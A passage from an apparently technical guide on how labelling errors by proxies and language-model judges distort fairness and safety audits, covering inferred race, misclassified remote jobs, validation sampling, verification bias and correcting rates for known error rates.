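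J is 0.70, and if these were errors in the outcome, the measured gap would be 7 points however large the two groups were. But here the auditor sorts people by the label, so each labelled group is a mixture of the two real ones. What matters is how mixed it is:

rejection rate of people labelled minority = precision × 30% + (1 − precision) × 20%

rejection rate of people labelled majority = NPV × 20% + (1 − NPV) × 30%

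NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of people labelled majority who really belong to the majority. Subtracting one line from the other gives:

measured gap = (precision + NPV − 1) × true gap

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, traces this formula to a 1973 paper by the economist Dennis Aigner. Unlike J, the multiplier depends on the sizes of the groups:

| | Minority is half of applicants | Minority is 10% of applicants |
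|---|---|---|
| Precision | 85% | 38.6% |
| NPV | 85% | 98.1% |
| Rejection rate, labelled minority | 28.5% | 23.9% |
| Rejection rate, labelled majority | 21.5% | 20.2% |
| Measured gap | 7.0 points | 3.7 points |

If 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority, the label correctly picks out 85 of them and wrongly adds 135 of the other 900. Most applicants labelled as minority therefore belong to the majority, and the labelled group's rejection rate is close to the majority's.

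When the minority is small, missing some of its members distorts the measured gap much less than wrongly including members of the majority. A label that misses half of the 100 minority applicants and makes no false positives leaves 50 of them among 950 people labelled majority, and the measured gap is 9.5 points. A label that finds all 100 but wrongly adds 5% of the majority gives a gap of only 6.9 points. When the errors are related to the outcome, however, misses can also distort the gap badly, so an auditor needs to check people labelled majority too.

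### Errors that depend on the outcome

Errors in a group label are differential if, among people who truly belong to the same group, the chance of being mislabelled depends on their outcome. Race inferred using addresses is prone to this because an address also predicts income, which affects lending decisions.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows how large the effect can be, using an invented town with 100 people from group a and 100 from group b. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from a and 30 from b, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b, a gap of 40 points.

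An auditor who knows only the addresses labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as a and everyone in the poor one as b, and so measures approval rates of 100% and 0%. Precision and NPV are both 70%, so errors unrelated to approval would have shrunk the gap to 16 points. Instead it grows to 100 points, because every member of b mislabelled as a was approved and every member of a mislabelled as b was rejected.

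Giving each person a single label in this way is called the *thresholded* method. In practice, auditors usually set a cutoff, such as a probability of 80%, and leave out anyone who doesn't reach it for any group. Chen and colleagues propose a *weighted* method that counts each person partly in each group. Someone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b. In the town above, the weighted approval rates are 70% and 30%, which are the true rates.

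The weighted method works there because neighbours from the two groups get the same treatment. Chen and colleagues also consider a lender that favours group b within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of b and 70% of a in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of b and 20% of a in the poor one. The last row of the table adds the opposite case, in which group a has the 10-point advantage in each neighbourhood.

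| Lender's policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Favours group b among neighbours | 10 points | 46 | 18.4 |
| Favours group a among neighbours | 30 points | 54 | 21.6 |

Weighting assigns both groups their neighbourhood's average approval rate, so it misses any difference between the groups within a neighbourhood. If group a is approved more often than group b in the same neighbourhood, the weighted gap (a's rate minus b's) is too small, and if a is approved less often, the gap is too large. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the method's only source of bias if the probabilities are correct.

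Like the weighted method, the thresholded method is biased by differences between neighbours, but it is also biased by differences between neighbourhoods. It labels people as b if they live where b is common, and in a segregated and unequal town these people are poorer than other members of b. In the last row of the table, the neighbourhood effect is large enough to make the thresholded gap too big, while the weighted gap is too small.

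Real mortgage data follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US applications from 2011 and 2012, which recorded the applicant's race, to compare the true disparities with those inferred from the racial mix of each census tract. The thresholded method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones because it correctly labelled only the Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated, and they had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. The weighted method understated the gaps because it cannot detect that white applicants tended to do better than their Black and Hispanic neighbours.

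Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and also increased the overstatement. The smaller error at 0.5 came from two biases that happened to offset each other, so it is no reason to prefer that cutoff. These tests used location alone because the public records contain no surnames. Errors with full BISG, which also uses surnames, may be smaller.

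The weighted method is easier for an auditor to interpret than the thresholded one. If there is good reason to think that minority applicants do no better than majority applicants with the same surname and address, the weighted gap is a cautious estimate of the real gap. No rule this simple applies to the thresholded gap.

### What the data cannot settle

Kallus and colleagues show that a better formula will not fix the audit, because different disparities can fit both of the auditor's datasets perfectly. The two datasets, the lender's records and the census, cannot be joined person by person. Both contain addresses and surnames, but only the lender's records contain decisions and only the census contains race.

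For example, in the town whose lender favours group b, 70 of the 100 people in the rich neighbourhood belong to a, and the lender approved 73 of the 100. It approved at most all 70 members of a, and at least 43, because the 30 members of b account for at most 30 of the 73 approvals. By the same reasoning, the lender approved between 0 and 27 members of a in the poor neighbourhood, where 30 people belong to a and 27 people got approval.

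Across the two neighbourhoods, the lender approved between 43 and 97 of the 100 members of group a. It approved 100 people in all, so between 3 and 57 of them were from group b. The gap is therefore between −14 and +94 points. The true gap of 10, the thresholded estimate of 46 and the weighted estimate of 18.4 are all consistent with everything the auditor can observe, and more applicants from the same two neighbourhoods would not narrow the range.

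The general rule, for each value of the surname and address, limits the share of people who both belong to a group and have the outcome:

- it is at least (group's share + outcome's share − 1), or zero if that is negative
- it is at most the smaller of the two shares

Kallus and colleagues prove that these limits give the narrowest range possible without further assumptions for the disparity between two groups. The range shrinks to a single number only if the proxies perfectly predict race or the decision wherever the two could vary. For example, in the town where the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody else, the addresses predict every decision, so the gap must be 40 points.

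Better proxies narrow the range. If the neighbourhoods were 95% a and 95% b, with the same 73 and 27 approvals, the gap would lie between 36 and 56 points, so the auditor could be sure that the lender approved group a more often. Kallus and colleagues obtained narrow ranges when they used genetic data as a proxy for race in a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Location and income gave wide ranges for mortgage lending, and a mild extra assumption only slightly narrowed the income-based range.

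An auditor can get a single figure by assuming that race and the decision are unrelated among people with the same surname and address. This assumption makes the weighted method correct, but it rules out unequal treatment of neighbours, which may be what the auditor is looking for. Even the bounds depend on the assumption that people with a given surname and address have the same racial mix among the lender's applicants as in the census. That will be wrong if, for example, one group in a neighbourhood is more likely to apply for a loan.

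### Inferred race in a regression

Regulators and companies often estimate disparities with a regression, which compares groups while holding factors such as age constant. Xin and colleagues tested how using inferred race affects the results. They used BIFSG to infer race from name and ZIP code for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral register records race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, gender and ZIP code.

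By Xin and colleagues' counts, BIFSG correctly labelled 91% of white voters and 65% of Black voters. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. They also show that such errors make the coefficient for an inferred group a weighted average of the real groups' effects. This extends the precision and NPV formula to several groups.

To isolate this mixing, they replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race, which removes any link between the labelling errors and the premiums. The table gives the extra monthly premium relative to white voters.

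| | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mixing alone would have cut the Black–white gap by 36%. With the actual premiums, using inferred race overstated the gap by 29%. The overstatement was 28% after controls for age and gender, and 31% after further controls for income, poverty and unemployment in each ZIP code. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the adjusted gaps were within about 5% of the correct values.

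The reason is probably the same as in Chen and colleagues' town. BIFSG is more likely to label someone Black in a heavily Black ZIP code, and premiums also depend on the ZIP code. Xin and colleagues found that BIFSG's errors varied with the local racial mix. They also found that the part of the errors not explained by this mix was still correlated with unexplained differences in premiums.

The data probably exaggerate the problem. Each premium is an average that depends only on ZIP code, age and gender, so race can affect it only through these three. ZIP code is also an input to BIFSG. Premiums that varied with people's own driving and credit records would be less closely tied to the proxy. Still, the results undermine the claim in the paper's abstract that proxy race systematically shrinks disparities. The mixing does shrink them, but correlated errors can more than offset this. A rule like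 Colorado's draft, which calls for further investigation when a disparity exceeds a set size, could therefore flag a fair insurer or clear an unfair one.

### The remote jobs that a language model missed

Language models can also produce group labels with differential errors, even without access to the outcome. Farahat studied the pay premium for remote jobs, using 35,618 LinkedIn postings from 2023 and 2024 that stated a salary. Qwen-2.5, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, labelled each job as fully remote or not from the posting's title and description. Farahat compared these labels with a field in which employers had marked 4,787 of the jobs (13.4%) as remote.

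The model labelled 2,450 postings as remote, and only about 300 of those labels conflicted with the employer's field. Most of those 300 postings were remote according to their text, so the model's actual precision was about 95%. But it missed 2,637 of the 4,787 remote jobs, or 55%.

The model missed better-paid remote jobs more often, with the miss rate rising from 50% in the worst-paid fifth of remote jobs to 59% in the best-paid fifth. Farahat compared postings within ten groups based on industry, experience level and type of work, and found that the remote jobs the model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. Random misses would have done limited damage, since remote jobs are a minority and the model produced few false positives.

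Posting length seems to explain much of this. The model caught jobs described as remote near the top of a short posting, but missed those described that way only once in a long one. It missed 45% of the shortest fifth of postings and 63% of the longest fifth, and longer postings tended to be for better-paid jobs.

Random errors shrink the measured pay gap according to the precision and NPV formula. Farahat shows that selective misses add an error of roughly the miss rate multiplied by the difference in pay between the remote jobs the model catches and those it misses. If a model misses half of the remote jobs, and these pay 8% more than the rest, the remote jobs it catches pay about 4% less than remote jobs as a whole. Unlike the error from random misses, this error doesn't shrink when remote jobs are rare.

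A regression on the model's labels gave a remote pay gap of 0.086 log points, or about 9%. Farahat then had 650 postings read by hand and used them to correct the estimate, which rose to about 0.14, or 15%. The uncorrected figure was therefore nearly 40% too low. Farahat also recalculated the gap with altered labels, treating the employer's field as correct:

| Labels used | Remote pay gap (log points) |
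|---|---|
| Employer's field | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model, false positives removed | 0.077 |
| Language model, misses removed | 0.153 |
| Same number of misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |

Removing the misses eliminates the error, while removing the false positives does not reduce it. About two-thirds of the error comes from which jobs the model missed, and one-third from how many it missed.

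The misses also change how the regression weights the pay gaps for remote and other jobs. The gap was larger in industries where remote work is rare. After correction, it was 0.12 to 0.13 log points for remote jobs and 0.20 to 0.21 for other jobs. The regression coefficient is a weighted average of these two gaps, with more weight on the smaller group's gap. The model's labels made remote jobs look about half as common as they are, which raised the weight on their gap from 81% to 92%. This change in weights accounts for about a fifth of the total error.

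A researcher who checked only the postings labelled remote would have found almost no errors. Farahat points to an earlier study of remote work in San Diego, in which researchers drew 1,000 postings and read only the 26 that their classifier had labelled remote. They found nine mistakes but could not learn how many remote jobs were among the other 974.

A single dataset gives little indication of how often misses do more harm than false positives. Farahat considers a label that misses half of all remote jobs, where 3% of jobs are remote. If the label's errors are random, Farahat calculates that false positives do more harm unless misses outnumber them by about 33 to 1. If the missed jobs differ from the caught ones by half of the true pay gap, that threshold drops to 1.4 to 1. An auditor therefore has to read some of the postings labelled "not remote" to know which kind of error does more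 harm.

The 95% interval for the study's corrected pay gap runs from about 0.08 to 0.19 log points and includes the uncorrected 0.086, so the hand-read sample alone cannot prove that the model's figure is wrong. The employer's field, which covers every posting, is stronger evidence. The miss rate also somewhat overstates the model's errors, because about half of the missed postings did not specify where the work would be done. Many of these listed their location only as "United States", and treating such postings as remote cut the miss rate to 28% and raised the uncorrected pay gap to 0.124.

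People's labels can depend on the outcome too. A human reader labelled 200 of the postings twice, once with the salary visible and once with it hidden by Farahat. When the salary was visible, the jobs the reader labelled remote were more strongly associated with high pay. The slope was about three times as steep, although the size of the difference is very uncertain with only 200 postings.

### One model for both labels

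Auditors increasingly have a language model label both the group and the behaviour in a single reading of a conversation, which can make the measured gap between groups larger than the true one. If the two labels came from unrelated sources with non-differential errors, the gap would instead shrink twice. For the 10% minority above and the judge from the running example, errors in the group label would reduce a true gap of 10 points to 3.7, and the judge's errors would then reduce it to 2.8.

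In *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020) define errors in two labels as independent if, for people with the same true group, outcome and background characteristics, the chance of any pair of labels is the product of the chances of each label. Otherwise the errors are dependent, meaning that a mistake in one label makes a mistake in the other more or less likely.

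Suppose that an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot is more dismissive towards non-native English speakers than towards native speakers. In 1,000 conversations, 200 are with non-native speakers, and the chatbot is dismissive in 10% of conversations with each group. A model labels whether the user in each conversation is a non-native speaker and whether the chatbot is dismissive. It labels 950 conversations correctly, but answers "yes" to both questions for the other 50, which are a random selection.

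| | Conversations | Labelled dismissive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled non-native | 240 | 69 | 28.8% |
| Labelled native | 760 | 76 | 10.0% |

The audit finds a gap of almost 19 points when the true gap is zero. Both labels have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.95, and each is about 96% accurate. The errors are non-differential, because the model wrongly labels 5% of non-dismissive conversations as dismissive for both native and non-native speakers. If the two labels' errors were independent and occurred at the same rates, the expected gap would be zero.

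The auditor needs reference labels for both questions on the same conversations to see whether the mistakes coincide. Checking the two labels on separate samples would not show this. Using a different model for each label should make the mistakes coincide less often, unless the two models tend to err on the same conversations.

Dependent errors can also be differential, for instance if a model that has labelled someone a non-native speaker then rates the chatbot's replies to them more harshly. Penning de Vries and colleagues simulated errors of both kinds in data on 33,007 heart attack patients to test their effect on the estimated benefit of statins. The odds ratio for a second heart attack rose from 0.57 with correct data to 1.12 with the errors, so statins appeared slightly harmful instead of protective.

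It is sometimes possible to learn the direction of an effect from such data, if not its size. VanderWeele and Hernán (2012), whose work on measurement error Bulbulia (2024) discusses in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, prove when the sign of an association between two imperfect labels reveals the sign of the real effect, assuming that there is no confounding. For yes-or-no labels with non-differential errors, the reasoning follows from one equation:

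measured covariance = J of group label × J of outcome label × true covariance + average covariance of the errors

The covariance is positive if the behaviour is more common in the group and negative if it is less common. When the errors are independent, the last term is zero, and the measured association has the right sign as long as both labels are better than chance. When the errors tend to go in the same direction, as in the chatbot audit, the last term is positive, so a positive association might come entirely from the errors, but a negative one must be real. When the errors are differential, a positive association is still trustworthy if any influence of the outcome on the group label, or of the group on the outcome label, works in the opposite direction.

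If the auditor had found no gap, even though labelling errors made "non-native speaker" and "dismissive" occur together too often, the chatbot would actually have been less dismissive towards non-native speakers than towards native speakers.

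## Choosing which outputs to check by hand

To estimate a judge's error rates, people have to add reference labels to a sample of the outputs it has labelled, called the validation sample. In an audit of 100,000 responses, people can usually label only a few hundred, and what the auditor learns depends on how they choose those responses.

A validation sample is internal if the auditor draws it from the outputs under audit, and external if it comes from elsewhere, such as a public set of labelled responses from other chatbots. An external sample saves labelling work if its labels already exist. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* states that an external sample can be used only if its cases are exchangeable with those under study. For an audit, this means that the judge has the same error rates on the external sample as on the outputs under audit.

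In *Validation of algorithms in studies based on routinely collected health data*, Ehrenstein, Hellfritzsch and colleagues give many reasons why this condition fails for medical records, including changes in diagnostic codes and differences between countries' health systems. They also warn that precision will look too high if the medical condition is more common in the validation sample than in the data under study. An external sample is therefore a particularly poor source for estimating precision.

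### What each sampling plan can estimate

Ehrenstein and colleagues distinguish three ways of assembling the sample:

| How the auditor picks responses | What the sample estimates directly |
|---|---|
| By the judge's label: some flagged, some passed | Precision and negative predictive value |
| By true status: some harmful, some harmless | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Without regard to either | All four |

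In the running example, 855 of the 875 passed responses are harmless, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 97.7%. Sampling by true status is only possible if somebody already knows the true labels, so in practice it usually means using an external sample, such as the 401 blood samples from uninfected people in the Santa Clara dispute.

A simple random sample avoids these restrictions, but it wastes labels when the behaviour is rare. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 records would contain about ten cases. If the algorithm found nine of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 60% to nearly 100%. Researchers therefore often check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged records.

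In the running example, 100 flagged and 100 passed responses would give, on average:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 64 | 2.3 |
| Not harmful | 36 | 97.7 |
| Checked | 100 | 100 |
| In the whole audit | 125 | 875 |

The columns give the right precision (64%) and NPV (97.7%). But an auditor who calculates along the rows gets a sensitivity of 64/66.3, or 97%, and a specificity of 97.7/133.7, or 73%, when the true figures are 80% and 95%. The sample contains most of the flagged responses but few of the passed ones, so misses are greatly underrepresented.

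### Verification bias

Epidemiologists call this error verification bias. It is worst when people check only the responses the judge flags. Reading all 125 flagged responses would reveal the judge's precision exactly but none of its 20 misses, so the judge would seem to have caught every harmful response in the sample. Such a check would also have failed to find Farahat's missed remote jobs.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It uses the two quantities that the sample estimates properly, precision and NPV, and combines them with the flagged rate, which the auditor knows for the whole audit:

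sensitivity = precision × flagged rate / [precision × flagged rate + (1 − NPV) × (1 − flagged rate)]

With the numbers above, harmful responses that the judge flagged make up 0.64 × 0.125 = 8% of the audit, and harmful responses that it passed make up 0.023 × 0.875 = 2%. Sensitivity is therefore 8/10, or 80%. Specificity is calculated the same way from the harmless responses. In an example from Bhasin and colleagues, with 50 of 100 flagged patients and 50 of 1,000 unflagged patients checked, the correction lowers the estimated sensitivity from 94% to 62%.

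The correction assumes that the choice of which outputs to check depended only on the judge's label. If reviewers picked the flagged responses that looked most alarming, or the passed ones that users had complained about, then precision and NPV are wrong too, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains for medical tests, and no formula that uses only the counts can correct them.

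Even with random selection, the corrected sensitivity can be very unstable, because each miss in the sample stands for many in the audit. Suppose the auditor reads all 125 flagged responses and a random 50 of the 875 passed ones. Those 50 contain about one miss on average, and the estimate depends heavily on the exact number:

| Misses found in 50 passed responses | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
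|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 82% |
| 2 | 22% | 70% |
| 3 | 8% | 60% |

To estimate sensitivity to within about 10 points either way, the auditor would have to read roughly 290 of the passed responses.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases, so its corrected sensitivity was 100%, but a single missed case would have cut that figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening programme in which a tenth of the 5,000 participants had the definitive test. The corrected measure of accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of 100 people who all had that test.

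Verification bias used to be common in medicine. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

AI researchers also often sample by the judge's label, and some are careful about what they conclude from such samples. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, checked 600 conversations that its classifier had put in one of three categories of interest and only 50 that it had left out. The paper states that recall remains unestimated. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), on the user profiles that language models invent, checked 100 claims from each of the judge's four classes, which suits its purpose of comparing precision between classes. Its reported accuracies of 89.8%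 and 95.0%, however, describe a sample with equal numbers from each class and could be quite different on the full set of claims.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Checking different shares of flagged and passed responses is an example of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the outputs into groups (strata) and samples at random within each. Unequal shares don't bias the estimate if the auditor knows them and weights each checked response by one divided by its probability of selection. With 100 labels in each stratum, a flagged response counts as 1.25 responses and a passed one as 8.75. The samples contain on average 64 harmful flagged responses and 2.3 harmful passed ones, so the estimated number of harmful responses is 64 × 1.25 + 2.3 × 8.75, or about 100, which matches the true number. Survey statisticians call this weighted total the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It requires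 every output to have some chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct a plan that never samples passed responses.

The remaining question is how many labels each stratum should get. The classical answer is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes as giving each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it:

labels for a stratum ∝ number of outputs in it × √[p × (1 − p)]

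Here p is the share of the stratum that is really harmful. A stratum deserves more labels if it is large or if its contents are hard to predict. For a budget of 200 labels in the running example:

- flagged responses: 125 × √(0.64 × 0.36) = 60
- passed responses: 875 × √(0.023 × 0.977) = 131

The flagged stratum gets 60/191 of the labels, or 63, and the passed stratum gets the other 137. Nearly all the passed responses are harmless, but they outnumber the flagged ones seven to one, so a small uncertainty about what share of them is harmful matters a good deal.

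| Plan for 200 labels | Flagged | Passed | Standard error of the estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 25 | about 175 | 1.9 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 25 | 175 | 1.4 points |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 1.3 points |
| Neyman allocation | 63 | 137 | 1.2 points |

A simple random sample would need about 400 labels to match the last row. Most of the improvement comes from using strata at all, and the exact split matters less.

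The best split depends on the values of p, which the auditor is trying to find out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls the exact version "oracle" allocation for this reason. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tried to predict the standard deviations from the judge's outputs. On one dataset of human preferences, this cut the mean squared error by 3% with one judge and 7% with another, compared with allocation in proportion to size. The paper also explains how the same rule can do harm. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that stratified allocation can save up to 12.9% of the human labels in a case where the judge predicts human ratings well in one stratum and badly in the other.

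An auditor can also estimate p from a small pilot sample, but the sample may contain no misses by chance. In the running example, this has a 30% chance of happening with 50 passed responses. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns that stratum no further labels. To prevent this, the auditor should set a minimum number of labels for every stratum.

### A separate sample for each group

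An audit that compares two systems needs reference labels from both. Pooled labels give only the judge's average error rates, which don't show whether the judge errs more on one system than the other. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) states that the validity of the estimates depends on whether the researcher validates separately by key variables such as exposure, which corresponds to the system in an audit. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* argues that, since validation samples are usually small, differential error is the most defensible default assumption.

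A hand-checked sample can easily leave out a whole group of outputs. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a ranking of security risks against a large collection of incidents sorted by a classifier. The classifier's precision ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. But all 323 precision checks came from the security incidents, so for the incidents of harm by AI the analysis had to start by assuming that any precision was equally likely.

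Using separate samples requires a lot of labelling. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false positive rates takes about 292 negative (here, harmless) responses per group, assuming rates of around 20% to 30%. If the rates are 5% and 15%, about 140 are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor has to label more responses than this because some will turn out to be positive. In Crayton's balanced sample, the reference rater judged 57% of responses free of unsupported claims, so finding 290 of them would take about 510 labels per prompt. Comparing sensitivity takes many more labels when harm is rare. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% from one of 70% takes about 290 *harmful* responses per system. If 10% of responses are truly harmful, the auditor would have to label a random sample of about 2,900 responses from each system to find that many.

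Crayton suggests starting with a cheaper check like the one on 300 matched pairs, which compared the judge's differences with the reference rater's. This tests the reported result directly, without needing a precise estimate of any error rate. The auditor then needs more labels only to correct the result.

### Hard cases

Many developers prefer to check difficult or borderline outputs because they expect the judge to fail there. This works well for finding failures. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 responses in the running example are borderline and that 40 of the judge's 65 mistakes are among them. Reading those 100 would uncover 40 mistakes, compared with six or seven in a random 100. But a developer who estimated the judge's accuracy from the borderline responses alone would get 60%, when its accuracy across all 1,000 is 93.5%.

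In Crayton's study, the judge's precision for the neutral prompt was 0.667 on a sample enriched with hard cases and 0.958 on a representative one. The size of the bias also varied between prompts. In the enriched sample, precision was slightly lower for a prompt that appealed to authority than for the original question with no follow-up (0.633 against 0.684), but in the representative sample it was much higher (0.966 against 0.794). The samples are small and many of the intervals overlap, so the reversal may be partly chance. Still, an enriched sample is no more reliable for comparing groups than for estimating accuracy.

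If the auditor defines "borderline" in advance, for instance by the judge's stated confidence, borderline responses form a stratum like any other. The auditor can then check random samples from that stratum and from the rest, and reweight the results. Interesting failures that engineers have collected over several months can't be reweighted this way, because nobody knows what share of the audited outputs they represent.

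### Hiding the judge's label, the system and the hypothesis

Raters who can see the judge's label may defer to it. If they sided with the judge on a fifth of its mistakes in the running example, they would count 9 of the 45 false positives as harmful and 4 of the 20 misses as harmless. Precision would then appear to be 71% instead of 64%, and sensitivity 85% instead of 80%. In the OWASP analysis, people labelled incidents blind so that the reference labels would not inherit the classifier's mistakes.

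Crayton recommends hiding the hypothesis and the expected direction of the result as well. In drug safety research, Ehrenstein and colleagues suggest having one person extract the medical records and another decide whether the patient had the side effect, so the second need not know who took the drug. An auditor can do the equivalent by removing system names and shuffling all the systems' outputs together. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did much of this. For each score, it drew 15 items from each of nine models, spread across the values the judge could give, and gave experts sheets that showed neither the model nor the judge's label.

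Blinding is imperfect, because raters may recognise a chatbot from its style and can often infer the prompt from the response. Blinding matters most when raters have a stake in the result, as a developer's staff do when they compare a new version with a competitor's system.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Ordinary confidence intervals and tests are unreliable when an auditor labels in batches and stops once the result looks clear. Auditors are tempted to do this because they rarely know in advance how many labels will be enough. If there is no real difference, an auditor who tests for one at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of finding one anyway.

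A confidence sequence lets the auditor check the results at any time and stop for any reason. It is a series of intervals, one after each label, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) builds its confidence sequence from imaginary bets. For every candidate value of the rate, two gamblers start with one unit of money each. One bets that the rate is higher than the candidate and the other that it is lower, and each new label changes how much money they have. If the candidate is the true rate, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 units. The method therefore rejects a candidate once either gambler reaches 40, and the remaining candidates form the 95% interval.

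The method also selects which outputs to label next. It predicts the error rate in each stratum from the labels so far and favours strata that are large and uncertain, as Neyman allocation does, but reserves some of the probability for sampling in proportion to size. Each label is weighted to account for its probability of selection. Poor predictions of the error rates make the audit longer but do not invalidate the interval.

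Lin and colleagues tested the method on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, aiming to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 points at 95.5% confidence. The median audit took 603 labels, compared with 4,021 for an earlier confidence sequence. The new method took 814 labels when records were chosen at random, so most of the reduction came from how it builds the interval and only a little from how it chooses records.

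A method that lets the auditor stop at any time can need more labels than one with a sample size fixed in advance. On a set of corrected image labels, the textbook interval with a fixed sample size would have needed 748 labels, while the new method needed 1,394. On names tagged in news text, the figures were 119 and 281. On the Kenyan data, however, the textbook interval would have needed 1,481 labels, more than the new method. The textbook figures understate the labels needed in practice, because they rely on a large-sample approximation and assume the true variance is known beforehand. An auditor who has a fixed budget and doesn't plan to look at the results early may do just as well with an ordinary stratified sample.

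Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version without the guarantee, to estimate species diversity in the same records. It needed a median of only 250 labels. Its interval contained the true value at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs, but contained it at every check along the way in only 71. The interval was therefore reliable in this test when labelling stopped by the planned rule, but it might not have been if the researchers had stopped whenever the answer looked convenient.

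The method applies to the share of harmful responses as well as the share of wrong labels, because each output contributes a fixed amount to either share once an expert has labelled it. It saves little labelling when all strata are about equally uncertain, and it treats the experts' labels as correct.

### What a fixed set of old labels can detect

Once people have labelled a set of outputs, an auditor can keep the set and rerun the judge on it every week. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls this an anchor set. The outputs and their human labels never change, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge must have changed. This is a risk with judges that run on another company's servers, because the company may update them without notice. If an update altered 2% of a judge's verdicts, 100 anchors would include at least one altered verdict 87% of the time. Some judges vary from run to run, so the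 auditor has to know how many verdicts normally change before treating a change as a warning.

Anchors cannot show that the judge makes more mistakes on a new system. In the earlier example, the judge's specificity was 0.95 on system A but 0.90 on system B. If all the anchors came from A, the judge's score on them would not change when B was added. Li describes anchors as a check on the judge's stability, not on its validity for the outputs being compared. Li's judges accepted failed patches more often from some coding agents than from others, and no set of old patches would have shown how large the difference was.

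Each new version of a system therefore needs reference labels on its own outputs. Rerunning the anchors takes no human time, so an auditor can do it daily and have raters label outputs only for new releases.

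## Correcting a rate with known error rates

An auditor who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the flagged rate to the true rate. The flagged rate is the false positive floor plus J times the true rate, so subtracting the floor and dividing by J gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J

In the running example, the corrected rate is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 0.075/0.75, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for disease surveys in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The formula doesn't use precision, so the share of harmful responses in the sample used to estimate the error rates can differ from the share in the audit.

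The same approach works for a judge with more than two labels. Lee and colleagues put the error rates in a matrix, in which each column shows how the judge labels responses from one true category. Multiplying this matrix by the true shares gives the judged shares, so multiplying its inverse by the judged shares gives the true shares. In the earlier three-label example, the judge labelled 40% of severe responses as mild, and for system B it labelled 160 responses mild and 120 severe. Those 120 are the 60% of severe responses that it labelled correctly, so there are 120/0.6 = 200 severe responses in total. The other 80 are among the 160 labelled mild, which leaves 80 that are truly mild.

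Correcting rates for more categories requires more reference labels, because a matrix for six categories contains 30 separate error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that assigns the middle grades of a six-grade scale too often, with 200 reference labels for 1,000 items. The correction cut the average overcount of "weak accept" from 62 items to 15, but the corrected counts varied two to five times as much as the uncorrected ones.

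The formula can also produce impossible values. If the judge in the running example flagged only 3% of a chatbot's responses, the corrected rate would be (0.03 − 0.05)/0.75, or −2.7%. Either chance made the flagged rate unusually low, or the judge's false positive rate on this chatbot is below 5%. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, which is reasonable for reporting. But the auditor should look at the negative number first, because a value far below zero is evidence that the error rates are wrong. Edwards and colleagues advise researchers who try a range of plausible error rates to discard any combination that gives an impossible result.

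### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and an error in any of them shifts it by a different amount. A one-point error in the flagged rate shifts it by 1/J points. For specificity the shift is (1 − θ)/J points, where θ is the true rate, and for sensitivity it is θ/J points in the opposite direction. If the three estimates are independent, squaring these effects, multiplying each by the variance of its estimate and adding them up gives the approximate variance:

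variance of corrected rate = [Var(flagged rate) + (1 − θ)² × Var(specificity) + θ² × Var(sensitivity)] / J²

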